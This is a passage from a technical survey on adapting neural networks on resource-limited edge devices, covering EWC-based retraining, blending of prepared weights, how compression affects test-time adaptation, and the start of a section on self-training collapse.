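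where λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the target data alone would move two weights by 1 each, with a curvature of 1, and λ is 1. A weight with F = 9 moves by 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, while one with F = 0.25 moves by 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

Rescaling a layer doesn't affect the EWC penalty. Doubling the scale of a weight doubles the distance it moves but divides F_j by four, so F_j (θ_j − θ*_j)² stays the same. The main objection to scoring whole networks by sharpness, that rescaling changes the score, therefore doesn't apply to EWC.

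*DIRA* (Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applies EWC to classifiers in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, which may need to adapt from only 2 to 100 pictures of a new environment. DIRA assumes that something else has detected the change and supplied correct labels. It retrains the network with the EWC penalty for ten passes over the pictures. Because the approximation holds only near θ*, DIRA starts from the original weights each time it retrains.

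With 100 labelled images of each corruption, DIRA raised a ResNet-26's accuracy on the most severe corruptions from 59.6% to 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 31.4% to 45.8% on CIFAR-100-C. Accuracy on low-contrast images rose from 19.2% to 60.2%.

The EWC penalty seems to account for only a small part of DIRA's success. When Ghobrial and colleagues retrained the network without it at a common step size of 0.01, accuracy never rose above that of the unadapted network. At a much smaller step size, ordinary retraining worked, and its accuracy converged with DIRA's as the number of pictures grew. DIRA had a clear advantage only with fewer than about ten pictures. Small steps keep the weights close to their starting values, roughly as EWC does, though EWC can distinguish important weights from unimportant ones.

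A later version, *DIRA-SS* (Ghobrial and Eder, 2023), doesn't need labels. It gives the network a second output branch that predicts whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The device rotates the pictures itself, so the correct answers are available for training. Training this branch on foggy pictures adjusts the early layers to fog, and the EWC penalty protects what the classifier needs from them. The table compares the two versions with other methods on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, all using the same ResNet-18 and 100 pictures.

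| Method | Needs labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 13.8% |
| TTT (rotation prediction, without EWC) | no | 16.4% |
| DUA (mixes old and new normalisation statistics) | no | 21.8% |
| New normalisation statistics only | no | 22.7% |
| DIRA-SS | no | 23.9% |
| DIRA | yes | 24.7% |

A hundred correct labels gave a gain of less than one percentage point over rotation prediction, and only two points over replacing the normalisation statistics. Standard training software updates those statistics by default during retraining. If DIRA also updated them, much of its gain may have come from the new statistics rather than from changes to the weights. Neither paper separates the two effects.

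DIRA-SS depends on the images starting upright. That is reasonable for a camera on a car, but less so for one on a drone that banks as it turns. Which images were used had little effect on accuracy. Over 200 repetitions on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy averaged 68.6% with five images (standard deviation 0.7 points) and 74.1% with 100 (0.1 points).

Both versions need a lot of memory for a small device. Besides the weights it is changing, the device stores the original weights and one F value for each. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights at 32 bits, these two extra lists take about 90 MB. They never change, so they could stay in flash, but the working weights, gradients and activations need RAM. Ghobrial and Eder ran their tests on a laptop and a desktop computer, and left compressed networks and limited hardware to future work. On CIFAR-10-C, a task small enough for a laptop, retraining took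 between three and just over six seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover about 60 to 120 metres with its network still using the unadapted weights.

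## Can a device switch to weights prepared before deployment?

The methods described so far compute changes to the network on the device. A developer who knows roughly how conditions will change can instead train several sets of weights in advance, on a server with labelled data, so that the device only has to choose among them. For example, if rangers may strap a wildlife camera to a leaning tree, the developer can rotate the labelled training pictures and train a separate network for each angle.

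Storing a whole network for each condition soon fills a small chip's flash memory. At 60 kB each, networks for every 10 degrees of rotation would take 36 × 60 kB = 2.16 MB, more flash than many microcontrollers have. Storing a few networks and blending their weights for the angles in between would take much less memory, but blending only works if the loss stays low between the stored weights.

### When can two networks be blended?

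Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two trained networks with the same layers. The blends on the straight line between them are (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is how far the worst blend's loss rises above the average loss of the two originals:

barrier = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

If both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the worst blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.3. Linear mode connectivity means the barrier is close to zero.

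Networks that share the early part of their training often have this property, but separately trained ones usually don't. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, point out that averaging the weights of two separately trained networks gives a network no more accurate than an untrained one.

One reason is the order of the neurons. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that replace negative values with zero. The first computes max(0, x) and the second computes max(0, −x), so their sum, the network's output, is |x|. A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order and also outputs |x|. The first neuron's input weight is 1 in one network and −1 in the other, which average to 0. The second neuron's input weights also average to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Swapping the second network's neurons makes its weights identical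 to the first network's, which removes the barrier.

In a larger network, reordering a layer's neurons with a permutation matrix P changes its weights W and constants b, and the next layer's weights V, as follows:

W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, V′ = VPᵀ

Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, so two training runs are very unlikely to end in the same ordering.

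Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021) that networks from ordinary training would probably have no loss barrier between them once their neurons were suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues look for such an ordering by pairing the neurons with the most similar weights, one layer at a time, and repeating until the pairings stop changing. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. They used this method to remove the barrier between two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10.

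Those ResNets were very wide, which is a problem for small devices. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that reordering removes the barrier for ResNet-20 only at 32 times the normal width, which means roughly 1,000 times as many weights. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers stayed large after reordering at normal and double width. Ito and colleagues also found that very wide networks hardly need reordering. At 32 times the normal width, averaging two ResNet-20s without it lowered accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points.

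Blending more than two networks is harder still. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that existing evidence supports only the claim that a network's neurons can be reordered to suit one other network at a time, not that a single order can suit several networks at once.

Reordering also can't remove every barrier. In the earlier example of a network that outputs w₁w₂x, the weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both give the correct output, x. Their average, (5.05, 5.05), gives about 25.5x, and reordering can't fix this because each layer has only one neuron. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that barriers can be arbitrarily large in some networks with several layers, even when reordering is allowed in the first two layers.

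### Networks trained on different data

A further problem for a developer who wants one network for clear weather and another for fog is that the two learn from different pictures. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) studied this by training two copies of a network from the same starting weights on different subsets of the data.

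Deep networks trained with small batches had barriers between them even when each network saw a random half of MNIST or CIFAR-10 with the same mix of labels. Larger batches or smaller training steps reduced the barriers and sometimes removed them. When one copy of a ResNet saw mostly the first five classes and the other mostly the last five, barriers appeared under training conditions that had avoided them with balanced halves.

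The most relevant test used satellite pictures taken at different wavelengths. The two copies trained on different wavelength bands, with settings chosen to keep them connected. The barriers were close to zero, but the blends scored up to 15% lower than the average of the two originals, and the drops were larger when the wavelengths were further apart. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that large-batch training had led to sharp minima that generalise poorly. Whatever the cause, a low barrier doesn't guarantee an accurate blend, so a developer has to measure the accuracy of the blends directly.

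### Training a whole line of networks

Instead of training networks separately and hoping that they connect, a developer can train the line between them. Wortsman and colleagues start with two sets of random weights, ω₁ and ω₂, and repeat these steps:

1. Pick a random number t between 0 and 1.
2. Form the blend θ = (1 − t)ω₁ + tω₂ and compute its loss on a batch of training data.
3. Use backpropagation to find the gradient for θ. The gradient for ω₁ is (1 − t) times this, and the gradient for ω₂ is t times this.
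4. Update both endpoints.

If t is 0.25 and the gradient for some weight is 0.4, the two endpoints get gradients of 0.3 and 0.1. Since each step may use any blend, training has to lower the loss along the whole line. The same procedure works for a triangle of three networks or a shape with more corners. It takes about as much computation as training one network, because each step runs only one blend.

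Without intervention, the networks along the line make much the same predictions, so Wortsman and colleagues add a penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between the endpoints, which pushes them towards right angles. On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, networks along much of the line were at least as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, and those near the middle were the most accurate.

All these networks learn the same task from the same data, so switching between them would not help a camera in fog. For switching to be useful, a position on the line has to correspond to something that changes after deployment. In Nunez, Horton and colleagues' *LCS* (2021), it corresponds to the degree of compression, so a device can use less computation when its battery is low or other programs are busy. In the next method, it corresponds to a change in the input.

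### Weights that depend on a sensor reading

Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace-Configurable Networks*, train D sets of base weights, θ₁ to θ_D, together with a small configuration network. The configuration network takes a description α of how the input has changed, such as a rotation angle, and outputs D coefficients. The device then classifies pictures with the blended weights

θ = β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + β_Dθ_D

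The coefficients β are positive and add up to 1, so θ is a weighted average. They are unrelated to the offset in batch normalisation, which is also written β. For rotation by an angle φ, the configuration network receives cos φ and sin φ instead of φ, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree give similar inputs. With D = 3, the configuration network has only 387 parameters.

Suppose a camera hangs at 60 degrees. The configuration network receives (0.5, 0.87) and might output β = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If a weight is 1.0, −0.5 and 2.0 in the three base networks, its blended value is 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8. The device computes every other weight with the same three coefficients.

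In training, the developer picks a random angle, rotates a batch of labelled pictures by it, blends the base weights for that angle and computes the usual loss. Backpropagation then updates the base weights and the configuration network together. The configuration network might learn to output the same coefficients for every angle, which would produce a single general-purpose network, so a penalty discourages similar coefficients for different angles.

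After training, each base network dominates in its own range of angles, with smooth transitions between ranges. Saukh and colleagues prove that the best weights change continuously with α, assuming that training never gets stuck in a poor local minimum. Without this assumption, the best weights could jump from one minimum of the loss to another.

### How accurate are the blends?

Saukh and colleagues tested ten kinds of change: rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness, contrast, saturation, sharpness, rotation of three-dimensional objects, and the pitch and speed of sound. The data were pictures of clothing (FMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, 3D models of objects (ModelNet10) and spoken commands. They compared the blends with three alternatives that used networks of the same size:

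- one network trained with augmentation, on inputs altered by every amount
- specialised networks, each trained and tested at one fixed setting
- a network trained on inputs after software has undone the change, for example by rotating each picture back

With one base network (D = 1), the method is the same as augmentation. For rotation, adding a few more base networks raised accuracy well above that of augmentation and close to that of the specialised networks. In some cases the blends beat the specialised networks, probably because each base network had learned from many settings. For colour changes, however, all the alternatives did about equally well.

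The advantage over augmentation also shrinks as the network grows, since a large enough network can learn every angle at once. There are a few exceptions, such as an upside-down "6", which even a large network can't distinguish from a "9" unless it is given the angle.

Blending can use far fewer parameters than building the tolerance into the network's design. On clothing pictures rotated by up to 180 degrees, a blended network with eight base networks reached 88.0% accuracy with 0.67 million parameters. TI-Pooling, which runs several rotated copies of each picture through the same layers, reached the same accuracy with 13.3 million. However, the blended network seems to have been given the correct angle, which TI-Pooling doesn't need.

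### Storage and speed on small devices

Base weights change only when the developer replaces them, so they can stay in flash. For a 60 kB network with three sets of base weights (D = 3), they take 3 × 60 = 180 kB of flash, and the blended network takes 60 kB of RAM. The configuration network adds about 1.5 kB at 32 bits per number.

| Prepared weights | Flash | RAM for weights |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained with augmentation | 60 kB | none, if read from flash |
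| Blend of three base networks | 180 kB | 60 kB |
| Twelve separate networks, one per 30 degrees | 720 kB | none, if read from flash |
| Thirty-six separate networks, one per 10 degrees | 2,160 kB | none, if read from flash |

Blending takes little computation. A 60 kB network holds 15,000 weights at 32 bits each, so blending three networks takes 45,000 multiplications. By comparison, the single 3×3 convolution in the earlier memory example takes about 2.4 million for every picture. The device blends again only when the angle changes, and it needs no labels, stored activations or backward pass.

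Saukh and colleagues consider storing specialised networks impractical on small devices. Judging by the table, this seems to depend on the chip. A microcontroller with 1 MB of flash could hold twelve networks of this size, so every picture would be within 15 degrees of a prepared angle, and the RAM would stay free. But blending covers every angle with a quarter of the flash.

The tests used two real devices. The first was an ESP32-S3-EYE camera board with 8 MB of external RAM, which classified traffic signs at random angles. A motion sensor on the board supplied the angle. An augmented network had to be four times as wide to match the accuracy of the blend of three. Compared with that wider network, the blend ran 7.6 times as fast and used 7.6 times less energy, 2.4 times less RAM and 4.9 times less flash. Reconfiguring took a tiny fraction of the time needed to classify a picture.

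These savings are relative to a wider augmented network. The board could instead have used the motion sensor's reading to rotate each picture upright and run one ordinary network, which would need no extra base weights. In the benchmark tests, this alternative was about as accurate as blending for rotation, but the device tests did not include it. Blending has a clearer advantage for changes that software can't undo, such as a three-dimensional object turned so that part of it is hidden. The RAM figure also depends on loading all the weights into RAM, as both networks did in this test.

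The second device was an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, with 256 kB of RAM and 1 MB of flash. It recognised five kinds of fruit from a colour sensor's readings in changing daylight, and a measurement of light intensity determined the blend. Wider and deeper augmented networks used more resources but were 10% less accurate, because the same fruit reflects different colours in different light. The augmented networks apparently didn't receive the light measurement, so part of the gain may come from that extra information, which a developer could also have given to an ordinary network as another input.

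If no sensor measures the change, the device can search for the correct α. Saukh and colleagues try different values and keep the one whose blend gives the lowest prediction entropy on a small batch. With batches of four or more images, accuracy was close to that with the correct α, but the search could take several hundred forward passes. The search also assumes, as TENT does, that confident predictions are usually right. Training can strengthen the link between confidence and accuracy by rewarding confidence at the correct angle and uncertainty at a random wrong one.

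### Choosing weights by type of corruption

For corruptions that have no angle to measure, such as frost on a lens or noise in a sensor, Rifat, Ashdown and Restuccia (2024), in *DARDA*, prepare weights for 15 types of corruption, and the device identifies which type is closest to the current one. They start with a ResNet-56 trained on clean pictures and fine-tune its normalisation layers and final classifier separately for each corruption. The other layers are shared, so the whole system needs about 17% more memory, whereas 15 extra copies of the network would need 1,500% more.

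To recognise a corruption, the device must separate it from what the picture shows. DARDA makes two half-size versions of each picture by averaging different pairs of neighbouring pixels. On a clean picture the two versions would be nearly identical, so much of the difference between them comes from corruption. A small network learns what to subtract from one version to predict the other. A second network turns the subtracted part into 128 numbers, called a signature. Training places signatures of the same corruption close together.

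After deployment, DARDA works as follows:

1. It computes the signature of each picture and finds the nearest of the 15 known corruptions.
2. When the nearest corruption changes, it loads the weights prepared for the new one.
3. It collects up to 64 representative pictures, balanced across the predicted classes.
4. When their signatures agree closely enough, it updates the normalisation statistics and fine-tunes the selected weights with backpropagation.

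To compute the loss in the last step, DARDA feeds fixed random noise into the network and converts the network's response into a signature for the weights. Fine-tuning then moves this signature towards the signature of the current corruption. The loss uses neither entropy nor pseudo-labels.

Rifat and colleagues tested DARDA on four corruptions not among the 15. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four of the prepared sets of weights. DARDA's choice for each corruption is in bold.

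| Test corruption | JPEG compression weights | Glass blur weights | Shot noise weights | Brightness weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatter | **84.0%** | 72.5% | 78.0% | 83.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 64.3% | **79.4%** | 39.4% | 52.8% |
| Speckle noise | 78.1% | 56.0% | **83.8%** | 66.7% |
| Saturation | 84.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% | **85.6%** |

DARDA chose the best of the four sets of weights every time. The harm from a wrong choice ranged from severe, with shot-noise weights on blurred pictures, to almost none, with brightness weights on spattered ones. But three of the four test corruptions clearly resemble one of the 15, so the test is weak evidence of how DARDA would handle an unfamiliar corruption.

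On streams of CIFAR-10 images, the full DARDA method misclassified 16.3%. The error rate rose to 22.7% when weights were selected but not updated afterward, and to 36.7% when they were selected without first separating out the corruption. The full method was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than RoTTA, the best of the five other adaptation methods compared. Because DARDA starts each new condition from stored weights, errors from the previous condition don't carry over.

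DARDA needs far more memory than a microcontroller has. It used 312 MB on average during adaptation, less than TENT (914 MB) and RoTTA (2,735 MB). Its forward passes took 42% more computation than TENT's because it checks every image for corruption, but it ran backward passes on only 2,294 of 10,000 images. Rifat and colleagues measured energy use on a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Jetson Nano, but they report the saving over the closest competitor as a factor of 1.74 in one place and 2.9 in another, so its size is uncertain.

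For each condition, a device can also store a mask that switches off some of the weights. *SCoPE* (2026) describes reconfigurable hardware that uses such masks for a series of tasks and skips the inactive weights. A mask takes one bit per weight, so for a network of 60,000 one-byte weights, each extra task would need 7.5 kB instead of the 60 kB needed for a full set of weights. However, a mask can only select among the existing weights, not change their values.

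### What the developer has to know in advance

A developer can prepare weights only for changes that somebody has foreseen and can reproduce in the training data. Rotating a labelled picture is easy and accurate. Adding artificial fog is less accurate, and there is no simple way to make pictures from one reserve look like those from another with different trees and animals. A network configured only for rotation would run in fog with weights chosen only for the camera's angle.

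Blending also works only if a few numbers can describe the change, which quickly gets harder when changes combine. Fifteen types of corruption form 105 pairs, before counting severities, and a tilted camera may also have to operate in fog and low light. Adding more base networks does not easily solve this, because Saukh and colleagues found training difficult when D was large and had to choose the step size and schedule carefully.

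Finally, the device has to detect the change correctly, which a later section covers. A mistake matters more as D grows, because each blend becomes more accurate at its own setting and worse at others. If a faulty motion sensor reads 90 degrees on an upright camera, the device will load weights for sideways pictures and misclassify animals that a single augmented network would have recognised. An attacker who can alter the sensor's reading could cause the same errors without changing the picture.

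## Does compression make a network harder to adapt?

Developers usually prune or quantise a network before putting it on a small device. This compression may make the network less accurate when conditions change, and it may also make the network harder to adapt. These are different problems, because a network could do badly in fog and still recover once it adapts. Researchers have studied the loss of accuracy for years, but until 2026, work on the loss of adaptability dealt almost only with quantisation.

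### Do compressed networks lose more accuracy?

Early results suggested that pruned networks cope worse with domain shift. Hooker and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 gradually during training and found that its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures fell by as much as 40%, although it still did well on clean ones. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) reported a similar pattern for several networks and pruning methods, and advised developers not to prune at all if unexpected shifts might occur after deployment.

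Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, attributed compressed networks' loss of accuracy on corrupted images to the choice of pruning method. They applied six methods to five networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing up to 95% of the weights. Two standard methods reduced this accuracy. The other four were based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could do as well by itself. Networks pruned with these four methods mostly matched or beat the unpruned networks.

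Newer results also depend heavily on the method. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) removed 90% of the weights from a ResNet-18 that averaged 78.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy fell to 67.7% with a pruning method called AdaSAP, 75.9% with HAP and 77.7% with their own method, which ranks weights by curvature times size. A developer could easily miss the drop with HAP, because accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 96.1% to 95.8%.

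Quantisation can also cause a loss of accuracy that tests on ordinary pictures largely miss. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) stored the weights of DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, in 4 bits. Its accuracy fell by 0.9 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but from 39.5% to 33.8% on low-contrast ones, the largest drop they report. A ResNet-50 seemed almost unaffected, but its size fell only from 97.8 MB to 91.0 MB. That is about the reduction expected from quantising the final classifier alone, so the result is weak evidence about quantised convolutions.

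There is also evidence that compression can make models more robust to some shifts. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) quantised ten models that match pictures with text. The 8-bit versions that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary pictures were on average 8.9% more robust to synthetic corruption, but slightly worse on natural shifts such as drawings and unusual photographs. Bouguerra and colleagues think that rounding obscures fine detail and makes the models rely on coarse shapes, which survive noise and blur.

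Losing fine detail would be a problem for a wildlife camera, which may need it to distinguish an animal from its surroundings. In a test on animals, simple quantisation widened the relative accuracy gap between expected and unexpected settings by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. Rotating the activations before quantising them prevented the gap from widening at 8 bits but not with 4-bit weights.

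### Testing whether a compressed network can adapt

Corti, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation*, studied structured compression, which removes or merges whole channels. (A channel is one of the feature maps that a layer produces.) Ordinary hardware runs the resulting network faster, whereas scattered zeros among the weights save little time without special support. They compared five methods:

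| Method | How it shrinks a layer | Needs sample data |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | removes the channels with the smallest weights | no |
| Folding | groups similar channels and replaces each group with its average | no |
| Wanda | removes channels using both weight size and typical activations | yes |
| Taylor | removes the channels that matter least to the loss, judging by its slope | yes |
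| Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) | removes the channels that matter least to the loss, judging by its curvature | yes |

The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and ViT-Base on ImageNet-C, with all 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Each compressed layer lost the same share of its channels. Sparsity, the total share removed, went up to 95% in ResNet-18. It went up to only 46% in ViT-Base because only the feed-forward layers were compressed.

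Corti and colleagues then adapted ResNet-18 with SAR, which minimises entropy on pictures the network classifies confidently, and ViT-Base with SPA, which compares each picture with a damaged copy. For each method, they also ran a supervised version that used the correct labels but changed the same parameters, with the same optimiser, step size and number of updates. If the supervised version works and the label-free one doesn't, the remaining parameters can still correct the network, and the problem is the training signal.

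At low sparsity, label-free adaptation worked nearly as well as supervised adaptation. The gap between them widened as sparsity rose, especially on ImageNet-C. This pattern held for most types of corruption and remained when Corti and colleagues subtracted the gap already present in the uncompressed network. They call the effect "silent plasticity loss" because a developer who tests a compressed network only on source data won't notice it.

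### How the training signal fails

Corti and colleagues trace the failure to the gradient of the entropy. For C classes with predicted probabilities p_c, differentiating the entropy gives

∇H = −Σ (log p_c + 1) ∇p_c

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters that adapt. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and adding the same constant to every coefficient changes nothing. Replacing the 1 with log C gives

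∇H = −Σ log(C · p_c) ∇p_c

If the network gives every class the same probability, then p_c = 1/C, each coefficient is log 1 = 0, and the gradient vanishes. Near that point, the gradient is tiny. Corti and colleagues call this gradient degeneracy. They found that predictions moved towards an even split as sparsity rose in most of their tests, so heavy compression leaves entropy minimisation with little gradient for updating the network.

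The opposite failure, which Corti and colleagues call active divergence, occurs when a compressed network is confident and wrong. The coefficients are then large, and the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

The camera with three species is an example of both. The table gives the direction in which each loss would push the scores for zebra, wildebeest and impala, in that order, if the animal is a wildebeest.

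| Predicted probabilities | Push from entropy | Push from the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | +0.03, 0.00, −0.02 | −0.36, +0.67, −0.31 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | +0.26, −0.13, −0.13 | −0.90, +0.95, −0.05 |

When the network's prediction is uncertain, minimizing entropy barely changes the scores, while training on the label still corrects them strongly. When the network wrongly predicts zebra with high confidence, minimizing entropy raises the zebra score, while training on the label lowers it. If that prediction had been correct, both would have raised the score.

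Large coefficients don't always produce a large update, though, because the probabilities barely change with the scores when confidence is extreme. At 99.9% confidence, entropy would push the zebra score up by only 0.008. Mistakes made with moderately high confidence therefore do more damage than those made with near certainty.

SAR can fail in both ways. Its filter leaves nothing to learn from if all the network's predictions are uncertain, and it keeps confident mistakes along with confident correct answers. SPA has a problem similar to the first. If compression makes the network's predictions uncertain for both an image and its damaged copy, the two predictions already agree and the gradient vanishes.

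### When the gradients start to conflict

Corti and colleagues checked how often this happens by averaging the label-free gradient over all the pictures for each corruption, doing the same for the supervised gradient, and computing the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A value of 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

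| Network and test | Adaptation method | Sparsity at which the cosine turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | SAR | 45–65% for the pruning methods, about 75% for folding |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-C | SAR | 1% or less |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-C | SPA | none up to 46% for Wanda, Taylor and OBD; several levels for magnitude pruning |

On CIFAR-10-C, the gradients agreed at low sparsity but conflicted most between 70% and 80% sparsity, which indicates that compression contributes to the conflict. Above 80%, the entropy gradient began to vanish.

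On ImageNet-C, removing 1% of a ResNet-18 is very unlikely to have caused the conflict. Entropy was probably a poor guide on this test even before pruning, because an unadapted ResNet-18 misclassifies most of the images, as it did in the DIRA-SS experiments. The entropy gradient was also larger than the supervised one at every sparsity, so SAR took large steps in a bad direction.

The results for ViT-Base look better, and Corti and colleagues attribute this partly to SPA's loss. But they tested ViT-Base only up to 46% sparsity, which is about where problems began for pruned ResNets on CIFAR-10-C. The comparison also used a different adaptation method for each network, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the architecture.

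Corti and colleagues also tested the explanation for SAR by using the true labels to remove misclassified pictures from those that had passed its filter. The cosine rose to about +0.9 in every case they examined, so confident mistakes were indeed causing the conflict. A device couldn't filter pictures this way because it wouldn't have the labels. The test measured only the gradient's direction before adaptation began, not the accuracy the network would have reached by adapting on the remaining pictures.

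### Compression or size?

Small size alone doesn't explain why heavily compressed networks lose the ability to adapt. Corti and colleagues trained small networks from scratch with the same architecture and number of parameters as the compressed ones. SAR continued to help these networks as their size fell, but it failed much earlier in the compressed networks, where the supervised version eventually failed too.

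The comparison probably makes compression look worse than it would in a real product. Corti and colleagues re-estimated the ResNets' normalisation statistics after compression, using four batches of training data, but describe no further training of the weights. A network that has just lost most of its channels is at a disadvantage against one trained at the smaller size from the start. Developers often prune a little, retrain, and repeat, as Liebenwein and colleagues did. Retraining might restore much of the ability to adapt, and testing this would be the most useful next experiment for developers.

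Some of the loss would be harder to undo, because the scales and offsets that SAR adjusts can strengthen or weaken a channel but can't restore one that pruning has removed. The supervised version has the same limit, which helps explain why both fail at high sparsity, but not why the label-free version fails first.

### Which compression methods keep a network adaptable?

Networks pruned with Wanda or Taylor recovered better than those pruned with magnitude pruning or OBD. Among the methods that need no sample data, folding did best. If two channels respond to stripes with weights of 1.0 and 0.8, magnitude pruning would delete the weaker one, while folding would replace both with one channel of weight 0.9, preserving some of what each detected.

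Corti and colleagues measured the difference by comparing the activations of the compressed and original networks, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance. In ViT-Base at 39% sparsity, the lowest-scoring layer was at about 0 with magnitude pruning and substantially higher with folding. A developer could compute this score before deployment. It predicted accuracy after adaptation well for ViT-Base but only weakly for ResNet-18, so it can't replace a trial of the adaptation method.

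Compression also makes forward-only adaptation less effective. Corti and colleagues tested FOA, which searches for prompts, and PEA, which corrects the activations layer by layer. Both improved less over no adaptation as compression increased.

They recommend choosing the compression method for adaptability as well as clean accuracy, and choosing the amount of compression together with the adaptation loss. This seems sensible, but the exact thresholds probably won't transfer to a microcontroller. All the tests used images, and ResNet-18 has over 11 million parameters. A network of 60,000 parameters has less redundancy and might degrade at lower sparsity.

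### What about quantisation?

Corti and colleagues did not test quantisation or unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights. For small devices, quantisation is the more serious omission, since nearly every network on a microcontroller uses 8-bit numbers.

The experiments with ZOA, a forward-only method, give a partial answer. Deng and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the extra loss that quantisation causes under shift is proportional to 1/2^(2n), where n is the number of bits. Each bit removed therefore multiplies it by four. Their results for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C are less regular:

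| Precision | No adaptation | ZOA, first round | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 54.2% | 59.7% | 5.5 |
| 6 bits | 47.7% | 54.3% | 6.6 |
| 4 bits | 48.0% | 52.1% | 4.1 |

A quantised network can still adapt, even at 4 bits. The table doesn't show a steady loss of adaptability, but the trend is hard to interpret because the 4-bit version used a different quantisation method. In a separate comparison, ZOA gained 12 points on the uncompressed network, so quantisation may well reduce the gain from adaptation. Without a supervised version to compare with, it is unclear whether a worse training signal or the coarser arithmetic would be responsible.

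### Choosing a submodel for each device

Instead of cutting down a finished network, a developer can train a network that already contains smaller ones. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Edge Model Adaptation via Elastic Architecture Search*, start with a supernet, a large network whose layers can run in several configurations. Each combination of configurations is a submodel, and all the submodels share weights. The supernet is also binary, which in principle lets a device store each weight in one bit. The system works as follows:

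1. A search builds a submodel layer by layer, choosing the width, filter size and grouping of each layer. It estimates the accuracy of each candidate using the shared weights, and subtracts a penalty for the number of parameters.
2. After 500 trials, it selects the best candidate that fits the device's budget.
3. The developer adds small low-rank modules, as in LoRA, and trains them briefly on source data.
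4. On the device, the submodel stays frozen and the modules adapt using pseudo-labels. A running average smooths their updates.
5. A server uses the adapted submodel to train similar submodels in the supernet, so that later searches start from better weights.

Since the submodels learn as part of the supernet, they may resemble small networks trained from scratch more than pruned ones, and so might keep their ability to adapt. Chu and colleagues didn't test this. They compared their submodels with standard networks, not with pruned networks of the same size, and they don't report the submodel's accuracy on ImageNet-C before adaptation.

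The submodel was slightly more accurate than a transformer of similar size. With 22 million parameters and the loss from PALM, an existing adaptation method, it scored 58.0% on ImageNet-C, while ViT-Small with PALM scored 57.1%. With SAR's loss, the scores were 57.1% and 55.2%. The difference in memory was larger, with the submodel using 1,027 MB on CIFAR-100-C with PALM's loss and ViT-Small using 1,742 MB.

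Sending what a device has learned back to the supernet also seemed to help. With a 400 MB memory limit, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 73.1% for the first submodel, 75.3% after fine-tuning and 76.5% for a new submodel from the updated supernet. But the server's update also trains the supernet on labelled source data, and that extra training could explain some of the improvement.

Chu and colleagues only simulated deployment, and their smallest memory limit, 400 MB, is nearly a hundred times the RAM of the STM32N6. The method currently suits a fleet of phones or single-board computers of different sizes better than microcontrollers. For a fleet of identical wildlife cameras, one search would be enough, and training a single small network of the right size might work just as well.

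## When does adaptation make a network worse?

A network that adapts without labels learns from its own predictions, so a mistaken prediction can lead to an update that makes the same mistake more likely. If this continues, the network can collapse and give nearly the same answer to every input. Adaptation can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses what it learned earlier, even when every update suits current conditions.

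### How one herd can teach a network a single answer

Suppose a camera tells zebras from impalas by d, the zebra score minus the impala score. A zebra picture contributes 1 to d and an impala picture contributes −1. The device adapts a single number, an offset b that it adds to d for every picture. If p is the predicted probability of zebra, one step of entropy minimisation with step size α changes the offset as follows:

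b ← b + α · d · p(1 − p)

The offset therefore rises whenever the network favours zebra, even when the animal is not a zebra. The table shows what happens with α = 1 when a herd of zebras passes and some impalas follow.

| Pictures so far | b | "Zebra" probability for a zebra | "Zebra" probability for an impala |
|---|---|---|---|
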